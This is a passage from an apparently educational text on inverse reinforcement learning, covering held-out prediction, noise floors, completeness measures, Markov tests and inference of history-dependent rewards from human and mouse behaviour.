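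Questions about pairs of trajectories could separate the two causes more directly. Suppose a robot carries one full cup and one empty cup, and a person chooses which one passes close to the laptop. Both plans have the same total fullness and the same total closeness to the laptop, so under every linear reward in these two features, the person is equally likely to choose either plan, for any β. Carelessness also moves the answers towards an even split. If the person protects the full cup in at least nine of ten such questions, with the order of the options shuffled, the feature list almost certainly lacks something, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 2 per cent of the time. Merker and colleagues choose the question whose answer should reveal most about the weights. Under their model, the answer to this question reveals nothing about the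 weights, so their method gives no reason to ask it.

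## Held-out prediction in simulated and recorded behaviour

Most demonstrations come from people who were not told what to care about. A common check on such data is to fit the reward to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest. The usual score is the held-out log loss, which is the average negative log probability that the fitted model gives to the choices left out of the fitting. Lower scores are better. A model that gives probability 1 to every held-out choice scores 0, and a model that gives probability 1/2 to each of two options scores ln 2, or about 0.693.

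### Comparing the loss with the best achievable

A high loss alone is not evidence against a linear reward. The table gives the expected loss per choice in the umbrella example for models trained on enough days to learn the carrying rates.

| Data set | Linear reward | Saturated policy model | Gap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0% |
| B | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 100% |
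| C | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 | 45% |
| D | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | Undefined |

As in the likelihood-ratio test, only the saturated model separates A from D. Its loss is the noise floor, the lowest loss any prediction from the weather can reach. Only the gap between the linear reward's loss and this floor is evidence against the linear reward or its error model.

The last column comes from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, who measure the share of predictable variation that a model captures:

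completeness = (naive loss − model's loss) / (naive loss − noise floor)

The naive loss here is the loss from guessing by coin flip. For C, the linear reward lowers the loss by 0.082 out of a possible 0.184, or 45 per cent. For D, the ratio is 0/0 because there is nothing to predict. As before, C's gap could be explained by either indifference or inattention on dry days, and both explanations predict every new day equally well.

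Multiplying the gap by twice the number of days gives the earlier likelihood-ratio statistics, such as 40.7 for C, apart from rounding. Held-out prediction thus measures the same misfit, without a chi-squared approximation but with less data. If the designer fits the models to 160 of C's days and tests them on the other 40, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.07, so a true gap of 0.102 would often not be distinguishable from zero. Cross-validation uses the data better. Fudenberg and colleagues split their data into ten parts, predict each part from the other nine, and average the results.

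### Estimating the noise floor

In practice nobody knows the floor, and a flexible model trained on limited data will have a higher loss. For large samples, each estimated parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, where n is the number of choices used for fitting. With 200 days from B, the expected log loss should be about 0.328 for the linear reward and 0.330 for the saturated model, so the linear reward should predict slightly better.

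Estimating extra parameters adds more to held-out loss in larger problems. On the earlier 100-cell grid, the saturated model has 290 more free parameters than the linear reward. Fitting them to 1,000 choices adds roughly 0.145 per choice to its held-out loss. A linear reward could miss almost that much predictable structure and still have the lower held-out loss, so beating a flexible model does not prove that the reward is linear.

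Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the floor with a lookup table, which predicts the average outcome in the training data for each combination of features. In one application, 471 people typed 21,975 strings of eight heads and tails that were supposed to look like coin flips. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, so the table had 2⁷ = 128 rows. Always predicting a 50 per cent chance of heads gives a squared error of 0.25. The table's error was 0.2441 when it used all the data, but 0.2592, worse than that baseline, when it used a random tenth.

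These figures suggest that the true floor is lower than 0.2441. Estimating 128 rates from about 19,800 training strings should add about 0.0016 to the squared error, which puts the floor near 0.2425. The same calculation predicts an error of 0.2504 with a fifth of the strings, which is what the researchers found. The best psychological model they tested had an error of 0.2492, making it 14 per cent complete relative to the table and about 11 per cent complete relative to the lower floor.

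Completeness also depends on which situations the record contains. If 90 per cent of C's days were rainy, the linear reward's completeness would be 87 per cent instead of 45, even though C's habits would be the same. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same dependence with people playing unfamiliar games. A model of limited strategic reasoning was 68 per cent complete on games where no action was always worse than another, and 97 per cent complete on games where one action did much better than the rest against a random opponent.

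A model can also be fairly complete just because it is flexible. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which is based on how well a model can fit synthetic data. If we draw a person's carrying rates in rain and on dry days at random and use squared error, the linear umbrella reward captures half of the predictable variation on average. The average is half because swapping "carry" and "leave" on dry days only would swap the parts the reward captures and misses. C's completeness on this scale is also 50 per cent, so the linear reward does no better for C than it does on average for someone with random habits.

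The saturated model is 100 per cent complete for everyone, so it is useful as a benchmark but not as a theory of anyone's preferences. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) attributes the high completeness of machine learning methods to their flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds a version of completeness that lowers a model's score if many of its parameter values predict badly. The original version suits a test of the linear class better, because the test is whether any weights fit.

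### New choices and new environments

Held-out choices usually come from the same environment as the training data, which makes them easier to predict than choices in a new environment. Suppose a designer sees C only on rainy days. On other rainy days, the fitted reward has a loss of 0.325, which is the floor. On dry days its loss is 1.204, far worse than a coin flip. A saturated model cannot serve as the benchmark here, because it makes no prediction for weather that is missing from its training data. The designer has to estimate the floor from choices made on dry days.

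Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish prediction within the same games from extrapolation to new ones. Splitting the observations at random tests the first, while holding out whole games tests the second. They expect some economic models that predict less accurately than machine learning in one setting to predict more accurately in another. A linear reward that predicts behaviour less accurately than a neural network on familiar roads may therefore predict it more accurately in a new city.

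A fitted reward may fail to transfer because the designer assumed the wrong dynamics, even if the true reward is linear in the features. The earlier walker, for example, wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, and so takes the detour on 90 per cent of days. A designer who assumes that the walker knows the truth can fit this with a negative weight on being near the river, and the held-out loss is 0.325. Once the walker learns that the bridge is open, they cross it on 90 per cent of days. The fitted reward still predicts the detour, so its loss rises to 2.083, about three times that of a coin flip.

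A more flexible reward would not have exposed this mistake beforehand, because a reward with a separate number for every state and action can reproduce any policy under any assumed dynamics. It can therefore predict perfectly in the old environment even when the assumed dynamics are wrong. The designer could ask the walker to choose between two paths that are plainly open, only one of which runs along the river. If the walker is indifferent, the river weight is wrong, and the detour had some other cause. It is also useful to check the designer's transition probabilities against recorded next states. This tests whether the probabilities are accurate, but the walker may believe different ones.

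### Simulated rewards that are not linear

In a simulation, the programmer knows the reward, the dynamics and the error model. Levine, Popović and Koltun used simulations in 2011 to test a method that models the reward as a flexible, non-linear function of the features. In one simulation, coloured objects were scattered on a grid. A cell was good if it was near objects of two particular colours, bad if it was near only the first colour, and neutral otherwise.

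If we set these rewards to 1, −1 and 0, being near the first colour raises the reward by 1 when the second colour is near and lowers it by 1 when it is not. No weighted sum of the two "near" features can produce both changes, for the same reason that no single umbrella weight fits A.

A simulated Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between a cell near the first colour and one far from it. The second colour is near both cells in half of the choices and near neither in the rest. The demonstrator picks the cell near the first colour 73 per cent of the time when the second colour is present and 27 per cent of the time when it is absent. The best linear reward predicts 50 per cent in both cases, with a log loss of 0.693, while the lowest achievable loss is 0.582. Because the simulation fixes everything else, the gap of 0.111 can only come from the reward class. Adding a feature for being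 near both colours removes the gap.

Noise shrinks the gap quickly. With β = 0.1, the gap is only 0.001, and a model with one extra parameter needs about 400 choices just to offset the error from estimating it. A designer who finds no gap in a small, noisy record has therefore learned little about the reward. Levine and his co-authors mainly scored their method by how much true reward its policies lost, rather than by how well it predicted choices.

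### Lotteries, roads and drivers

Recorded human choices don't come with a known reward. Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 answers from 179 students, who gave the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries with two possible prizes. The table shows the squared errors from tenfold cross-validation.

| Prediction | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery | 103.81 | 0% |
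| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility raises each prize to a fitted power, then averages the results, weighted by probability. Prospect theory also transforms the probabilities. Both use the same three numbers, the two prizes and the probability of the first, so prospect theory's improvement comes from combining them differently. Expected utility and the lookup table each make the same prediction for every student, so differences between students can't explain the large gap between the two models. Students as a group responded to the lotteries in a consistent way that this version of expected utility can't represent.

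This is close to a case of a missing combination of given features, but it does not show that the students have a preference the features cannot represent. The students may want to treat probabilities this way, or they may consistently misjudge them. The expected utility model also had only one free parameter, so a different utility curve might have done better.

Much of the remaining error reflects differences between people. When the researchers sorted people into three groups by their answers to five lotteries, the lookup table's error fell to 55.45. The 65.58 figure came from different people and lotteries, so the comparison is rough. Still, some of the apparent noise became predictable with more information about each person.

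Route choice offers larger data sets but less clear comparisons. Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps model with 360 million parameters improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A model this large can improve routes by learning about individual roads as well as by combining known features in new ways. The improvement therefore shows that the model is useful, but not that travellers' preferences are non-linear in the known features.

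Zhao and Liang (2023) replaced the linear reward in a route choice model with a neural network that also used the context of the trip, such as its destination. On taxi trips in Shanghai, the new model predicted routes better than conventional choice models, even for destinations absent from the training data, which is a stronger test than holding out trips at random. But the new model differed from the conventional ones in its features, flexibility and fitting method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these improved the predictions.

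To learn more, a designer could make these changes one at a time, with the same trips held out each time:

1. Fit a linear reward to the original features.
2. Fit a flexible reward to the same features.
3. Add the context to the flexible reward.

An improvement at the second step would suggest that a combination of features is missing, and an improvement at the third would suggest that a quantity is missing. Neither result would be conclusive. For example, a driver taking someone to the airport may care more about speed, but may also pay more attention to the traffic.

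Weights fitted to driving in one situation may also predict poorly in another. In 2020, Naumann and others used inverse reinforcement learning to fit cost functions, which are rewards with the sign reversed, to human driving in three kinds of scenario. Their work could be extended by using the weights from one scenario to predict choices in another. With A, the umbrella weight fitted to rainy days has a loss of 0.500 on other rainy days and 1.332 on dry ones. A similar gap for drivers would show that one set of weights is not enough. The cause could be a missing feature for the type of scenario, but different people may also have driven in each scenario, or the same people may have driven more carelessly in some.

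### Preferences that depend on the last choice

So far, the floor has been the loss of the best prediction from the current state. This can be far too high if the person's choices depend on the past. Suppose someone eats either crisps or nuts every day and switches from the previous day's choice 90 per cent of the time. Over a long record, they choose each snack about half the time. Both snacks are always available, so the current state never changes, and the best prediction from it has a loss of 0.693. The linear reward matches the saturated state model, so the person looks like D.

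A model that is also given the last choice has a loss of 0.325. Relative to this lower floor, the linear reward's completeness is 0 per cent instead of undefined. If the designer adds yesterday's snack to the state and a feature for repeating it, a linear reward with a weight of −2.20 on repetition fits perfectly. Without yesterday's snack in the state, the saturated state model used as the benchmark could not distinguish this strong preference against repetition from noise.

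Adding the last choice is easy, but a preference may depend on a longer history, such as whether someone has collected a key before reaching a door. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such rewards from behaviour. It represents the reward as a reward machine, a small set of internal states that tracks what has happened so far.

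The coin-flip strings show that dependence on the past need not come from a preference. People tend to avoid long runs because they expect random sequences to correct themselves. Fudenberg and colleagues paid people only if a computer could not identify their strings as human, so they had reason to suppress this tendency, but it appeared anyway. Predictions based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59 per cent of the full table's improvement. A designer who treated this tendency as a preference would conclude that people enjoy alternating, when they were trying and failing to be random.

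### Tests of the Markov property

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test of whether the past helps to predict the next state once the present state and action are known. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train a second model to predict the previous state and action from the current ones.
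3. Multiply the errors of the two predictions and average the products over the record. If the process is Markov, the average should be close to zero.
4. Repeat this for many transformations of the data and time gaps, and reject the Markov property if the largest average exceeds a simulated threshold.

The transformations are waves of random frequency, which let the test detect forms of dependence that an ordinary correlation would miss. If the test rejects, the researchers add another past observation to the state and repeat the test.

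They applied this test to hourly records of six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The state consisted of blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. With one, two, three and four hours of measurements in the state, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours, using a threshold of 0.01. A treatment policy based on four hours of measurements had the highest estimated value of the ten history lengths they tried.

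However, this tests the environment, and it assumes that actions depend only on the current state. The person who alternates snacks would pass, because their choices do not affect what is in the cupboard tomorrow. To test the demonstrator, we can apply the same idea to the choices. We can code crisps as 1 and nuts as −1. The state model predicts an average of 0 every day, so its errors equal the coded choices. For someone who switches 90 per cent of the time, the average product of today's error and yesterday's is −0.8. If the choices were independent, the standard error over 100 days would be about 0.1, so an average of −0.8 is clear evidence that they are not.

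A hidden state can cause a rejection too. Shi and colleagues simulated a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a player listens for it, hearing it on the correct side 70 per cent of the time. Because the tiger never moves and no single sound reliably shows where it is, earlier sounds help to predict later ones. At a significance level of 0.1, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about the significance level.

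### Mice with changing goals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which reward can depend on the past in two ways. An animal can switch between hidden modes, such as looking for water and going home, each with its own reward. Within a mode, the reward can also depend on the animal's previous locations.

The researchers first simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid. In one mode it received a reward at home, and in the other for arriving at a water cell or leaving it, but not for staying there. They fitted several models to 80 per cent of 200 trajectories, each 500 steps long, and tested them on the rest. All four models that switched between modes predicted better than a model with a single maximum-entropy reward. Only the model that included the previous cell and let the current cell influence switching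 recovered the true rewards accurately. Here the improvement does identify a history-dependent reward, because the researchers had built one in.

They then used recordings of 10 thirsty mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One location provided water, at most once every 90 seconds. The recordings gave 238 trajectories of 500 steps, of which the researchers again held out 20 per cent. Both kinds of history dependence improved the held-out likelihood. In an "explore" mode, the fitted reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1.

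The mouse may prefer to leave the port, but a simpler reading is that it wants water and has learned that none will come for a while. On that reading, the state is missing the time since the last drink, and if the designer added it, a fixed reward for water might explain the same behaviour. Making water available at all times would help distinguish the two readings, since a mouse that stays at the port to drink more would not have a general preference for leaving.

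Models that included the last three or four locations predicted even better than the model with two, so the model with two had not reached the noise floor. Ke and colleagues suggest this may be because the mice don't know the whole labyrinth and rely on where they have been. If so, the longer history is a proxy for the mouse's knowledge of where it is. The split tests prediction for new trajectories more than for new animals, because the 238 trajectories came from only 10 mice.

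In a second data set, mice wandered around an empty arena. Ke and colleagues defined the state as the current movement, such as grooming, sniffing or running, and the action as the next movement. They used 159 trajectories of 300 movements each. This time, adding the previous movement to the reward made the models' predictions worse, which they took as a sign that the behaviour was Markov.

There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. The state in these data is already the mouse's last choice, so the simpler model could express a preference for alternating. The longer history also increases the number of reward values across five modes from about 400 to about 3,600. By the 1/(2n) rule, with roughly 38,000 training movements, the extra values could lower the held-out score by about 0.04 per movement, which could hide a small dependence on the past. The researchers also acknowledge that merging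 repeated movements made the time between steps vary.

The single maximum-entropy reward was a weak baseline in this data set. It scored −2.206. If this is an average per movement, as its size suggests, assigning equal probability to all nine movements would have scored slightly better, at −2.197. Beating this baseline is therefore no evidence for any particular reward. Brain recordings of dopamine levels gave a more independent check, and their correlation with the fitted rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across the five modes.

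### Distinguishing variety, habit and a hidden state

The person with the snacks may not care about variety. Perhaps a housemate puts crisps at the front of the cupboard one day and nuts the next, and the person takes the front packet on 94.7 per cent of days. Successive choices then differ 90 per cent of the time, as before, and predicting from the last choice again gives a loss of 0.325.

A longer history helps separate the two explanations. If the person only wants something different from yesterday, the loss stays at 0.325 however many earlier choices the model is given. With the housemate, the loss falls to 0.262 when the model is given the last two choices, and approaches 0.207 with a long record, which reveals the housemate's pattern. A loss that keeps falling therefore suggests a hidden state, although a preference that depends on several past snacks could also make it keep falling.

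An experiment would be more informative. Suppose the person chooses crisps on day 1, a researcher decides what they eat on day 2, and they choose freely again on day 3. The table shows how often they would choose crisps on day 3.

| Explanation | Given crisps on day 2 | Given nuts on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a change from the last snack eaten | 10% | 90% |
| Habitually alternates their own choices | 10% | 10% |
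| Follows the housemate's pattern | 90% | 90% |

The three explanations predict the ordinary record equally well from the last choice, but they make different predictions in this experiment. The experiment still can't separate every habit from a preference, because a habit triggered by the last snack eaten, whoever chose it, would produce the result in the first row. The researcher could then offer payments for repeating a snack to find out how much the person will give up for a change.
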